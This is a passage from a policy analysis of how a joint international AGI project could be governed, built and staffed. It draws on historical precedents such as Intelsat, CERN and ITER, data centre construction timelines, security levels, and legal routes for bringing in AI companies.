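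The other founders' power to stop an amendment is less certain. MacAskill's summary of the plan includes the condition that two thirds of the founders must agree to major decisions, but the draft treaty mentions only votes. Governments outside the founding group could buy up to 23%. If they bought 15%, they and the United States would have 67% of the votes, enough to rewrite the treaty even if all eight other founders objected. Adding MacAskill's condition to the treaty would prevent this, because six of the nine founders would then have to agree.

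### Renegotiating with a country that hosts AGI

MacAskill's voting rules only matter if the host country obeys them, so he also proposes safeguards. Half of the project's computers would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part of them, so that nobody could read the weights unless two thirds of the founders agreed.

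If this worked, the United States could not unlock the weights alone, because doing so would take six founders. The other eight founders could unlock them without the United States and run the model on their own half of the computers. A country that seized the data centres on its territory would therefore get the computers but not a usable model, and its former partners could still run theirs.

The model is most vulnerable while it is running, because an ordinary AI model needs its weights in readable form to work. A host country that took over a data centre during normal operation might be able to copy them. It could also disconnect the shutdown switches, since they would have to act on equipment inside its borders. The secure chips that Brundage wants might reduce the risk, but the developers in the host country would still know how they had built the model.

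The allies' leverage outside the project could shrink too. Their threat to withhold chipmaking equipment works only while the United States needs that equipment. Forethought points out that this dependence could end once the United States owns enough chips to develop AGI. If AGI then helped the country build its own chip industry, five years might be long enough to remove the threat.

The reverse happened with Intelsat. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans gained by waiting. AGI could make the lead grow, and Forethought accepts that the United States might then be less willing to trade later influence for early control. The members could still renegotiate if the host wanted to keep its partners or if the technical safeguards held. Otherwise, the clause would depend on the host's goodwill when the host needed the others least.

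The founders could improve their chances by agreeing on minimum terms before AGI exists. For example, they might decide that the largest voting share falls to 40% if the deadline passes without an agreement. The United States would then gain nothing under the treaty by delaying, although it could still break the treaty.

### CERN began building before its treaty was in force

CERN's interim body was mainly a planning council, but it did much more than write plans. In *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN*, the physicist Kowarski divides the early history into a planning stage and an interim stage. The idea of a joint laboratory gained support after the French physicist Louis de Broglie sent a message to a conference in Lausanne in 1949, and UNESCO, the United Nations organisation for education, science and culture, passed a resolution in 1950. In February 1952 European governments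 opened for signature an agreement that set up a provisional council to plan the laboratory.

The council chose Geneva as the site that October. It also had teams designing the accelerators, and after some team members visited the American laboratory at Brookhaven, the council switched to a new and more powerful design for the larger machine. The interim body therefore made two of the laboratory's most important decisions before governments had signed the permanent convention.

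Nine countries signed the convention on 1 July 1953, and CERN records that the remaining three intended to follow shortly. CERN's *Verdrag tot oprichting van een Europese Organisatie voor kernphysisch onderzoek*, the Dutch publication of the convention, shows in its preamble that governments had extended the interim agreement the day before the signing. Without the extension, the council might have had no legal basis while parliaments considered the convention.

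Ratifying the CERN convention took almost 15 months. The convention entered into force on 29 September 1954, after France and Germany had ratified it, according to CERN's *The European Organization for Nuclear Research is born*. Builders had already started work at the site that May. The first accelerator started running in 1957 and the larger one in 1959.

Starting construction a few months early saved CERN little time relative to the length of the project. The accelerators took years to build regardless of the legal work, and CERN gained more by starting to design them in 1952 than it would have from quicker ratification. Starting on Brundage's secure data centres during the negotiations would save an AI project time in the same way.

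### ITER's treaty was the easy part

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. The idea goes back to a meeting between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in Geneva in November 1985. Scientists then spent years designing the reactor, and formal negotiations on the organisation began in 2001. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the agreement in November 2006.

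The members of ITER, the international fusion project, agreed to apply its founding agreement provisionally, as far as their own laws allowed, until it entered into force in October 2007. This let the new organisation recruit staff and prepare the site in the 11 months after signing, though those months turned out to matter very little.

Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* reports that in 2011 construction delays moved ITER's planned start of operation from 2016 to 2019. A year later it moved to 2020, and in 2016 the members set a new date of 2025. The current schedule, from 2024, has operation starting in 2034, 18 years later than planned before the 2011 change.

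The latest delay is less severe than the move from 2025 to 2034 suggests, because the members also changed what the start would involve. ITER (2024) describes the planned 2025 start as a brief, low-energy test with little scientific value. Under the new schedule, 27 months of research should begin in 2034 on a more complete machine. The reactor's magnets should reach full energy in 2036, about three years later than previously planned, and operation with deuterium-tritium fuel should begin in 2039, about four years later.

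ITER is more useful as an example of shared management than as a guide to how long it takes to install computers, since no one has built a comparable fusion reactor, whereas companies already build large data centres. ITER's members make much of the machine in their own countries and supply it as finished parts, so one late or faulty part can hold up assembly for everyone. In 2014 an independent report described the project as in a malaise and recommended overhauling its management. An AI project that promised each member a share of the equipment contracts could have similar problems.

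### Preparatory commissions

Three bodies that deal with nuclear and chemical weapons had preparatory commissions. Their experiences differed greatly, mainly because the treaties required ratification by different numbers and sets of countries.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took the least time to start. Its statute opened for signature in October 1956, and a commission of 18 governments began preparing a budget, a first work programme and the first general conference. To enter into force, the statute needed 18 ratifications, including at least three from Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, so no particular one of these five had to ratify. The statute entered into force in July 1957, and the conference met that October.

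The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and was to enter into force 180 days after the 65th ratification, which happened in April 1997. During those four years, its preparatory commission drafted inspection procedures and began training inspectors, but it had no legal power to send them into chemical plants. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) started inspections within about two months of the convention's entry into force.

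The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, opened for signature in September 1996, cannot enter into force until all 44 countries on a list of states with nuclear reactors ratify it, so any of them can block it. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The commission set up to prepare the permanent organisation has now existed for thirty years.

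The preparatory commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has built most of a worldwide network of more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, which detects underground explosions and shares the data with member states. The network recorded all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. But the commission cannot order on-site inspections until the treaty enters into force.

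A preparatory commission for an AI project could likewise build a secure data centre, hire safety researchers and perhaps monitor large computing sites whose owners agreed. It could do this for decades if its members kept paying. It could not enforce a ban on frontier training elsewhere, so a plan that depends on such a ban needs a condition for entry into force that no single rival can block. The IAEA's rule is a useful compromise because it guarantees that several of the most important countries take part without letting any one of them stop the rest.

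### Start-up times compared

The table gives calendar months from the first serious international step, and the agreement column counts to signature. The starting point is partly a matter of choice, so ITER appears twice. For Intelsat the count begins with the 1962 Act, because talks with other governments followed it. Starting from Kennedy's public commitment would add 15 months to every figure for the interim agreement.

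| Project | Start of the count | Agreement | Entry into force | First working result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, interim | US Act, August 1962 | 24 | 24 | 34 (commercial service) |
| Intelsat, permanent | Conference, February 1969 | 30 | 48 | Already working |
| CERN | UNESCO resolution, June 1950 | 37 | 51 | 86 (first accelerator) |
| ITER | Geneva summit, November 1985 | 252 | 263 | About 580 (planned for 2034) |
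| ITER | Formal negotiations, November 2001 | 60 | 71 | About 390 (planned for 2034) |
| IAEA | Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech, December 1953 | 34 | 43 | 46 (first general conference) |
| OPCW | Working group, March 1980 | 154 | 205 | 207 (first inspections) |
| Test-ban treaty | Negotiations, January 1994 | 32 | Not in force after 394 | 153 (detection of North Korea's first test) |

The last column lists very different achievements. Organising a general conference is much easier than building an accelerator, and Early Bird was a small satellite based on technology that American companies and agencies had already tested. The closest equivalent for an AI project would be its first frontier training run.

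Among the projects that had to build something new, Intelsat was by far the fastest, taking 10 months from signature to a working result. CERN took 49 months from the signing of its convention, or 66 from the interim agreement of 1952. Intelsat was faster partly because its members signed an agreement that took effect at once and because Comsat had already ordered the satellite. An AI project could copy the legal arrangement within months if a few governments wanted to, but this would save much less time if the project then had to wait for its computers.

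## How long it takes to assemble the computing capacity

American companies that start from bare land take about 8 to 16 months to switch on the first part of a very large AI data centre, and 16 to 32 months to reach roughly a gigawatt of computing equipment. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts (MW), or enough electricity for about 750,000 American homes. A joint project would have to go through the same steps unless it could obtain computers that somebody else had already installed.

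### The steps and what delays them

A developer needs land, a building permit and usually an air-quality permit for its generators. Local opposition can delay these or stop the project. *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) reports that American voters rejected data centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November 2026. Building in Europe might not be easier. According to The Week's *Data centers*, Google had to stop work on two sites in Finland after local protests led to an environmental review.

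Electricity now causes the longest delays. The insurance broker Howden calculates that since 2000 the power going to American data centres has grown by an average of 19% a year, while grid capacity has grown by 2%. American power projects that opened in 2025 took a median of five years to go from requesting a grid connection to commercial operation, according to Berkeley Lab research cited by Osmonbekov (2026) in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*. A data centre can sometimes connect sooner than a power plant, but it may have to accept a provisional connection that the utility can interrupt when the grid is short of power. Gillett (2026) argues in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* that the United States has enough electricity but has difficulty delivering it to the right places.

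The queue for connections also contains many projects that nobody will build. TechRadar's *'How do you know what's real?'* reports that developers have requested 1,066 gigawatts for American data centres, of which the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects utilities to serve about 28%. Many developers ask several utilities to connect the same project. When the utility company Exelon began to require financial guarantees, the data centre demand it considered highly probable fell from 18 gigawatts to about 11. A joint project could benefit from such rules, because governments can give guarantees that speculators can't.

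Some companies avoid the queue by generating their own power. The developers of Stargate, OpenAI's group of data centres, are building 6.8 gigawatts of their own generating capacity, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. But gas turbines are scarce, and power plants also need permits and fuel. In New Mexico, regulators blocked a gas pipeline for a planned data centre, and Oracle gave formal notice to protect itself financially in case the project was late or cancelled.

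Buying chips takes less time, at least for moderate orders. The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* that orders of up to $1 billion take about half a year. Very large orders may require chipmakers to expand, which takes about two years at an existing factory and four or five for a new one. Demand from data centres has pushed up the price of memory. According to TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x*, the shortage of chips and memory should ease by late 2027 or early 2028, but the shortage of power could halt new construction by 2030.

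Once a building has a roof, workers install the power and cooling equipment, put in the racks of chips and connect them with high-speed networks. Epoch AI's *Data centers buildout speeds* allows 150 days for this work. The operator also has to find faulty chips and connections before relying on the machines for a long training run. Two buildings at Stargate's site in Abilene, Texas, looked complete from the outside in March 2026 but probably did not start operating until May.

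Many of the earlier steps can overlap. A developer can apply for permits before it has all the money, order chips during construction, and open one building while constructing the next. The last five months are harder to shorten, since the racks need a roof, power and cooling. As a rough rule, the first building opens five months after the slowest of construction, power and chips. If construction takes 10 months, chips 8 and power 24, the building would open after 29 months, and faster construction would save no time.

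### How long recent sites took

Epoch AI dates the largest sites from satellite images, permits and company statements. The table uses its pages on *Colossus 2*, *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* and *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*. The MW figures cover computing equipment only, without cooling, and the months run from the start of land clearing.

| Site | Land clearing | First part working | Later size |
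|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | February 2025 | 239 MW after 8 months | 946 MW after 16 months |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | February 2024 | 398 MW after 16 months | 1,037 MW after 32 months |
| Abilene, Texas | May 2024 | 103 MW after 16 months | 824 MW after 29 months |
| Shackelford, Texas | August 2025 | None after 11 months | 1,400 MW planned |

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, started Colossus 2 beside an existing building and installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner. Its first site, Colossus 1, took only 122 days, but the company was refitting a closed Electrolux factory, according to CRE Daily's *Colossus 2 Becomes Fastest Growing AI Data Center In The World*. A joint project could do the same if a member had a suitable factory with a strong power supply and tolerated gas turbines nearby.

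The durations depend heavily on when the count starts. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) gives seven months for the first seven buildings at New Carlisle, counting from the start of construction in September 2024, while Epoch AI gives 16 months, counting from the first land clearing. Cleanview gives 12 months for the first two buildings at Abilene, counting from when the walls began to go up. Even Epoch AI's longer count leaves out some preparation, because the substation that powers the two Abilene buildings dates from 2022. A project without a site should therefore add the time it needs to find one and arrange the power.

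Companies also miss their dates. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast when several sites would reach a gigawatt of total power, including cooling. Total power is typically about 1.3 times the power of the computing equipment. By that ratio, New Carlisle reached a gigawatt in March 2026 instead of January, Colossus 2 by June instead of February, and Abilene in November instead of July. Meta's Prometheus was forecast to reach a gigawatt in May but is still short of it in November, with 676 MW of computing equipment according to Epoch AI's *Data centers*.

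These comparisons are approximate, since Epoch AI expects one in five of its power estimates to be wrong by a factor of more than 1.4. Still, all four sites belong to experienced companies with plenty of money, so the delays suggest that a new organisation should allow several spare months. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh expects 50 to 60% of American data centre projects to miss the one- or two-year schedules their developers want.

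A joint project could start training before a whole site is complete. Colossus 2's first phase had computing power equal to about 278,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the unit Epoch AI uses. If each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and training uses 30% of that, the first phase could perform 10^27 FLOP, the amount above which MacAskill's treaty would require approval, in 139 days. The complete Abilene site could do it in 38 days.

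The largest sites keep growing, however. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. At that rate, a project that took two years to match today's record would have less than a fifth of the new record holder's power. Current plans point to slower growth. Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, should have 2,263 MW of equipment when Microsoft completes it in 2028. That is less than twice the 1,246 MW in Epoch AI's newest figure for Colossus 2.

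### Build, lease, pool or take over

A joint project could build a site, lease one, pool its members' computers or have a member government take over a site by law. The times below for building and leasing draw on Epoch AI's data, while those for pooling and takeover are rough guesses.

| Method | Likely time | Likely cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build new | 8 to 16 months for a first phase, 16 to 32 for about a gigawatt, plus any wait for power | About $44 billion per gigawatt of equipment | The site may be too small by the time it opens |
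| Lease | Days for a thousand chips, months for a large site that is free or nearly finished | At least $7 billion a year per gigawatt, plus electricity, interest and profit | The owner controls the building and may have other customers |
| Pool members' shares | Weeks or months after an agreement | Little new money, but members lose the use of their computers | Scattered computers suit large training runs badly |
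| Take over by law | Weeks or months, longer if the owner goes to court | $31 to $39 billion to compensate the owners of a site like Abilene or New Carlisle at cost | It works only inside the country that passes the law |

The leasing figure assumes that the owner recovers the cost of the computing hardware, about $30 billion per gigawatt, over five years, and the other $14 billion over fifteen. An owner in a seller's market could charge much more.

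Leading AI companies already lease on this scale. Amazon owns the chips that Anthropic uses at New Carlisle, and Oracle owns the ones OpenAI uses at Abilene. Anthropic also uses Colossus 1, a 340 MW site that belongs to its competitor SpaceXAI, according to Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer*. A joint project could lease capacity in the same way, even from a company that did not want to join.

The hard part is finding a large site that nobody else is using. New capacity opens often, so the project might bid for buildings that are nearly finished. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists 434 MW of additions at three American sites between 31 October and 5 November 2026. Companies also pull out of projects, as OpenAI did with an expansion at Abilene.

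CFG prefers buying to leasing. It argues that a European project renting from foreign cloud companies would face the same dependence and security risks that Europe already has with chips. This objection is weaker for a project that includes the United States, although its other members would still depend on American owners.

If the owners of the five sites with the most computing power pooled 20% of each site's capacity, the project would have the equivalent of 970,000 H100s, nearly as much as the whole Abilene site. But the computers would be in five places, and those at New Carlisle use Amazon's own chips, so engineers would have to adapt their software to run on them.

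The chips in a large training run have to exchange data constantly, and CFG warns that long distances between them make training much less efficient. CFG would allow at most five campuses, each big enough to train a leading model by itself. A pool is more useful for work that engineers can divide, such as safety tests, small experiments and running finished models, so it suits the early steps of Brundage's plan.

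A government with the necessary legal powers could take over a working site faster than anyone could build one. But it would need the technicians to stay, and it might have to deal with several companies. At Abilene, for example, Crusoe put up the buildings, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. The project would also take a frontier lab's computers, perhaps while trying to persuade the lab's researchers to join.

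The project could probably start soonest by leasing a site for the first training run while it builds its own. If leasing took six months and building took 24, work could begin 18 months earlier, though the project would have to pay for both sites.

### Security level 5

RAND's security scale matches each level to the attackers it should stop. In CFG's summary, level 3 can probably stop criminal groups and disloyal employees, and level 4 can stop most standard operations by the most capable cyber institutions. Level 5 should plausibly stop most of those institutions' top-priority operations, which might have budgets of about $1 billion. Brundage wants level 5 in place before members pool their capability work.

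CFG proposes lower levels at the start, with level 1 or 2 for open research and level 3 or 4 for sensitive research, beginning with level 3 for access to models. Level 5 might follow as the research becomes more valuable. The CFG budget therefore gives little idea of what a level 5 data centre would cost.

RAND's recommendations for protecting model weights from the strongest attackers include completely isolated networks, physical limits on how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights, and hardware that lets people use a model without copying it. Some of this hardware would have to be developed first, so money alone can't guarantee that it will be ready by a given date.

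The owners of an existing site could add guards, vet the staff again, remove other customers and rebuild the network. If the chips lacked suitable protection, the project would also have to replace them, which would be much more expensive because computing hardware makes up about two thirds of a site's cost. It would also have to check that no spy had tampered with the equipment before the conversion. Conversion therefore looks realistic for level 3 or 4. For level 5, the project might have to wait for the next generation of chips, which the owner would eventually want to buy anyway.

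A project that insisted on level 5 could have working computers before it was willing to use them for its most sensitive training. In the meantime, it could use them for safety research on models that are already public, or rent them out.

### Public budgets and public speed

CFG's project would have a budget of €30 to €35 billion over three years, or about €10 to €12 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. At $1.15 to the euro, that is 54 to 63 times the project's annual budget.

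This makes CFG's plan look smaller than it is, because the four companies divide their money among many sites and also invest in ordinary cloud services and warehouses. CFG would buy 200,000 Nvidia units with two AI chips each, which is about as many chips as there are at Abilene, the world's second-largest site by computing power. CFG puts the cost of equipment and buildings at €24.5 billion (about $28 billion), and Epoch AI puts Abilene's at $31.2 billion. The rest of CFG's budget pays for staff, energy and operations.

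The budget could therefore buy one of today's leading sites, although CFG probably underestimates how much electricity it would need. CFG assumes 470 MW of equipment, while Abilene needs 824 MW for a similar number of chips. The larger problem is that after three years, the companies will have built bigger sites and the budget will have run out.

Raising the money could take time too. CFG thinks it unrealistic to take the whole amount from the existing EU budget, and suggests that member states borrow together or share the cost with companies. The EU borrowed far more during the COVID-19 pandemic, over €700 billion. CFG adds that if the research failed, the project could recover much of its investment by renting out the computers.

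The EU's AI gigafactories, large data centres funded with public and private money, are a good test of how fast public bodies can move. The European Commission announced them in February 2025. That April it asked for informal proposals, and by June it had received 76, covering 60 possible sites in 16 countries. In July it proposed a change to the law behind EuroHPC to give the gigafactories a legal basis. The member states adopted the change in January 2026. After that, the EU still had to collect formal bids, choose the winners and get the sites built.

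SpaceXAI began clearing land for Colossus 2 in the same month as the Commission's announcement. When the member states adopted the legal change 11 months later, the company already had 239 MW of equipment running and was adding cooling for more.

The comparison is a little unfair because the EU was setting up a programme for many countries and bidders, whereas a joint project could choose one site directly. But a project that used the EU's normal procedures would take about as long to get permission to start as SpaceXAI took to build its first phase. The Commission had dozens of proposals within a few months, so a lack of interest from companies was not the obstacle.

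### What MacAskill's siting rules would add

The training runs MacAskill describes, up to ten times larger than companies would attempt, could by themselves lengthen the schedule considerably. Epoch AI estimates that lead times grow by about a year for every tenfold increase in computing power, although it considers an increase of four months possible. On past trends, a company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay it until about 2035.

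Governments could save some of this time. MacAskill suggests that they order power plants, waive environmental rules, redirect electricity from other users and remove zoning restrictions. They could also promise to buy a very large number of chips, so that Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC could safely expand. They would have to make this promise early, because even upgrading an existing chip factory takes about two years.

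The five largest AI data centres are all American, so under MacAskill's equal split between the United States and the other founders, the project could lease or take over its American half much sooner than the rest. The foreign half would probably determine the schedule. MacAskill notes that electricity is generally cheaper in the United States and that new power is easier to add there than in many other countries.

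The division would also be expensive if the project wanted to train its largest models at one site. If its US site matched Colossus 2's 1,246 MW, the project would need another 1,246 MW abroad. At Epoch AI's typical price, the two halves would cost about $110 billion. The foreign half could run finished models or train others, but the project would pay for twice the capacity its largest training run could easily use.

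Installing shut-off switches for the leaders of all nine founding countries should add little time to building a new site, because workers could put them in along with the other power equipment. Existing sites would be harder, because the owner would have to accept that foreign leaders could turn off its building, and other customers would probably have to leave. Engineers would also need to keep hackers from using the switches to stop a training run or get into a network that level 5 security is supposed to isolate.

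How strictly the project applied the half-and-half rule would matter most in its first years. Suppose it could lease 1,000 MW in the United States immediately but had only 200 MW elsewhere. If the rule applied from the first day, the project could use only 400 MW in total, and could not use the other 800 MW of American capacity until the foreign sites caught up. If the founders instead set a date by which the halves had to be equal, the project could start at full size up to two years sooner. In the meantime, however, most of its computers would be in the United States, which MacAskill's rule is meant to prevent.

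## How existing companies would be brought in

A joint AI project could take over a frontier lab's staff, model weights and code, compute, customer contracts, and ownership. It could also take over some of these without the others. Anthropic, for example, uses chips that belong to Amazon and SpaceXAI but remains a separate company.

Owning a company is also different from controlling it. The US government took a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, according to Dolan's *Automatic for the people?*, and Intel still runs its own business. By contrast, the government usually owns no shares in weapons makers such as Lockheed Martin, but as Bostrom points out in *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI*, it is their main customer, decides which of their employees get security clearance, and stations its own staff in their factories.

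A lab could therefore put its engineers under the project's direction and keep its shareholders and customers. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* proposes a consortium on roughly these terms. Companies would contribute staff and some of their intellectual property in return for a share of the revenue and permanent access to what the consortium builds. They would still sell their own products and, within safety limits, could still develop their own basic models. These terms might attract companies, but the consortium would give its best technology to companies that compete with it.

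The table shows what would move under five possible routes.

| Route | Staff | Weights and code | Compute | Customers | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Work for the project but keep their employer | The project owns the new models | The project supplies it | Stay with the company | No change |
| Allied partnership | Stay with the partner companies | The partnership trains the model and may license copies | The partnership buys the newest chips first | Licensed companies serve them | No change |
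| Purchase and merger | Move to the buyer unless they resign | Move to the buyer | Moves to the buyer | Move to the buyer | Moves to the buyer |
| Compulsion | Can resign | Move with nationalisation, but a lesser order might not reach them | The government can direct some of it | Wait while the company fills government orders | Moves only with nationalisation |
| Closure and rehiring | Apply to the project one by one | Stay behind unless the project buys them | Becomes free to lease or buy | Lose the service | Shareholders keep a company without its main business |

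### Contracting development to a company

MacAskill's plan, written for Forethought, would leave the existing companies privately owned. The member governments would sign the treaty, choose one or more labs, and pay them to develop AGI, much as Intelsat's members used Comsat. The project would own the resulting models, and the members would vote on whether a company could sell them.

The draft treaty does not mention the training code and methods a contracted lab brings. If the lab kept these secret, the project would own a model that it could not improve without the lab's help. The members could include a licence to the code in the contract, although the lab would probably charge a lot for it.

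MacAskill expects companies to want the work because the project's training runs would be much larger than their own. Companies could also buy shares in the project, which would give them part of the profits but no votes.

The draft treaty treats the choice of lab as a major decision, which requires two thirds of the votes. The founders would probably choose a lab before many outsiders had invested, and the draft does not specify whether unsold shares count towards the total. If they do, the founders need almost all of their combined 67%. With equal holdings, each of the eight allies would have about 1.9%, so any one of them could block the choice by refusing, which would leave the others with 65.1%. If only the founders' shares count, the United States holds 52 of the 67 percentage points, or 78% of the votes, and could choose the lab alone.

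If the treaty also required two thirds of the founders to agree, as in MacAskill's summary, the United States would need at least five allies no matter how the members counted the shares. The founders should settle this before they sign, because the first contractor will be hard to replace once it has built the project's first model.

Contracting disrupts a lab less than the other routes. Nobody has to value or buy the company, and its researchers keep their employer and colleagues. But its managers still answer to shareholders, who may want the company to keep its best people on its own products.

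### A partnership between the United States and its allies

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes a partnership of democratic governments and private companies that would grow in five phases. First, the governments agree on money, partners and sites, and order the next generation of AI chips, since companies will already have ordered the current one. The partnership then uses those chips to train a frontier model as a pilot. If the pilot goes well, the partnership buys the following generation of chips and trains another model. The remaining company and national projects join in the fourth phase, and agreements with adversaries follow in the fifth.

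The legal basis would be agreements between governments and contracts with companies. Belfield compares the structure to the Joint Strike Fighter, an American-led military aircraft programme with one main contractor and subcontractors in several countries. Cloud companies would contribute their experience of running large computing clusters, and frontier labs would contribute their experience of developing models. Belfield thinks the US government would probably make the decisions after consulting its partners, and its security agencies would protect the site.

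The partnership would use access to chips to bring in the labs that had stayed outside. Manufacturers would sell it their most advanced chips first, and perhaps exclusively for a time. The partnership could resell these chips after moving on to the next generation. An independent company could still train smaller models or build products on the partnership's models. Belfield distinguishes this arrangement from a ban on private frontier training, but it might have much the same effect on a company that could not buy enough chips to compete.

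He expects a decision on a new generation every one to two years. The partnership has to complete two generations before the fourth phase, which suggests that the last labs would join two to four years after the first chip order. Until then, a company could work on the pilot while training its own frontier models. Companies would find this easy to accept, but the partnership would compete with its own members for most of its start-up period.

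### Purchase and merger

In one version of Bostrom's proposal, a single American corporation, which he calls AGI Corp, takes the lead. Anyone in the world could buy ordinary shares. Governments could subsidise the company and restrict its competitors' access to chips. Investors would then expect it to win, so it could raise money cheaply and buy its competitors. The US government could agree not to enforce antitrust law against these purchases. It could also require a licence to develop AGI and give one only to AGI Corp. Bostrom takes no position on whether one company would be better than several.

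AGI Corp could buy the other labs partly with its own shares, so it would need less cash than a government would. The purchases would use ordinary company law, which courts and investors already understand. Bostrom sees this familiarity as an advantage over a new international organisation, especially if AGI is close.

A merger alone would only create a larger American company, but several governments could oversee it if they held shares with extra votes. In Bostrom's example, an ordinary share has one vote and a class C share has 1,000. If AGI Corp had a million ordinary shares and 1,000 class C shares, the class C holders would have half the votes and about 0.1% of the profits. He suggests that the United States could offer other countries the right to buy class C shares in return for restricting chip exports. If MacAskill's nine founders held most of the class C shares, AGI Corp would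 be close to a joint AI project.

Bostrom also wants to make it difficult for any government to seize AGI Corp. The company could put some of its intellectual property in foreign holding companies and spread its data centres over several countries, and American leaders would promise not to nationalise it. These protections might reassure foreign investors, but they would help AGI Corp resist if governments later decided to turn it into an intergovernmental project. Governments that wanted to keep this option would have to write it into the company's charter before selling the shares.

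### What the Defense Production Act allows

The US government can also order companies to help. Its main power to do so is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to increase production for the Korean War. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains what the law might mean for an AI company.

The government can require a company to fill government orders before anyone else's, and it does this regularly, including for software. A joint project might get first access this way to a finished model or to rented computers.

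Under the US Defense Production Act, the president can make a company accept a contract and can control how it distributes materials, services and facilities. The government used the second power to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War. It has seldom used it this way since, although it redirected medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. The same power might let the government assign part of a company's computing capacity to a joint project, provided the president judged that this would promote the national defence.

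The Act is less clear about weights. Under its regulations, a company can normally refuse an order for something it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. A lab that sells access to its model but not the weights could argue that it does not supply the weights. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military appeals court whom Rozenshtein quotes, thinks the law would need to state clearly that companies must supply products they do not ordinarily make. Several government agencies take the broader view that they can already require this. An order to retrain a model would be harder to defend because the result looks more like a new product, and the company might also claim that the order violated its freedom of speech.

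The Act also does not help with ownership. At a Senate hearing covered by the legal publication Lawfare, Senator Jack Reed pointed out that it does not mention equity stakes. And an order to a company does not prevent its engineers from resigning.

Section 303 of the Defense Production Act lets the government pay to expand production. Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026) describes its use to expand oil production and refining through purchases and financial support. The government might be able to support chip factories or power equipment for a joint project in the same way.

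Congress must periodically renew all these powers, so a project that expected to use the Act for several years would depend on repeated renewals. The extension in force in February 2026 ran until September, and the law firm Akin was still reporting on the oil measure in late October.

### The threat against Anthropic

In February 2026 the US government came close to using the Act on a frontier lab. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the military from using its AI model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered that all the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use" within 180 days. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on Tuesday 24 February and gave him until Friday to agree. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports that officials threatened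 to use the Act to obtain the software if Anthropic refused, and to declare the company a supply-chain risk.

By Friday the administration had apparently dropped its threat to use the Act. According to Lawfare, it instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and banned the company's products across the government, and both actions had serious legal problems. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), lawyers at Jones Walker, describe the original threat as probably the most expansive attempt at AI regulation in American history.

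The government never issued the order, so no court ruled on it. Rozenshtein thought the Act's wording slightly favoured the government if it only wanted Claude on different contract terms. He expected Anthropic to obey under protest, because refusing can be a crime, and to ask a court to suspend the order. Courts can sometimes do this within days, so a joint project that relied on compulsion could get a lab's help quickly but lose it within days.

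Threats may be more useful than orders. Other leading AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, but Anthropic refused, and the government ended up with less access to Claude than before. A joint project would need much more from a lab than a contract change, including years of cooperation from researchers who could easily find other jobs.

### Taking ownership, and what it would cost

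A government that wanted a whole lab would have to pay for it. The Takings Clause of the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property without "just compensation". The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) applies this clause to recent proposals for AI companies.

The most ambitious of those proposals is Senator Bernie Sanders's planned bill, which would require OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and other leading AI companies to transfer half their stock to a public fund. PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes* reports that the government would get voting shares and equal representation on each board. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), which strongly opposes the plan, describes it as a one-time 50% tax that companies would pay in shares. Owners receive nothing in return for a tax, but if courts treated the transfer as a taking, the government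 would owe them the value of half of each company.

Companies might also demand compensation for their secrets. xAI challenged a California disclosure law, arguing that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets without payment. Lawfare reports that in March 2026 a federal court refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that disclosing the general information the law requires would endanger any secrets. xAI appealed. A lab would have a better case against an order to hand over weights or training code, because that would expose far more than the California law does.

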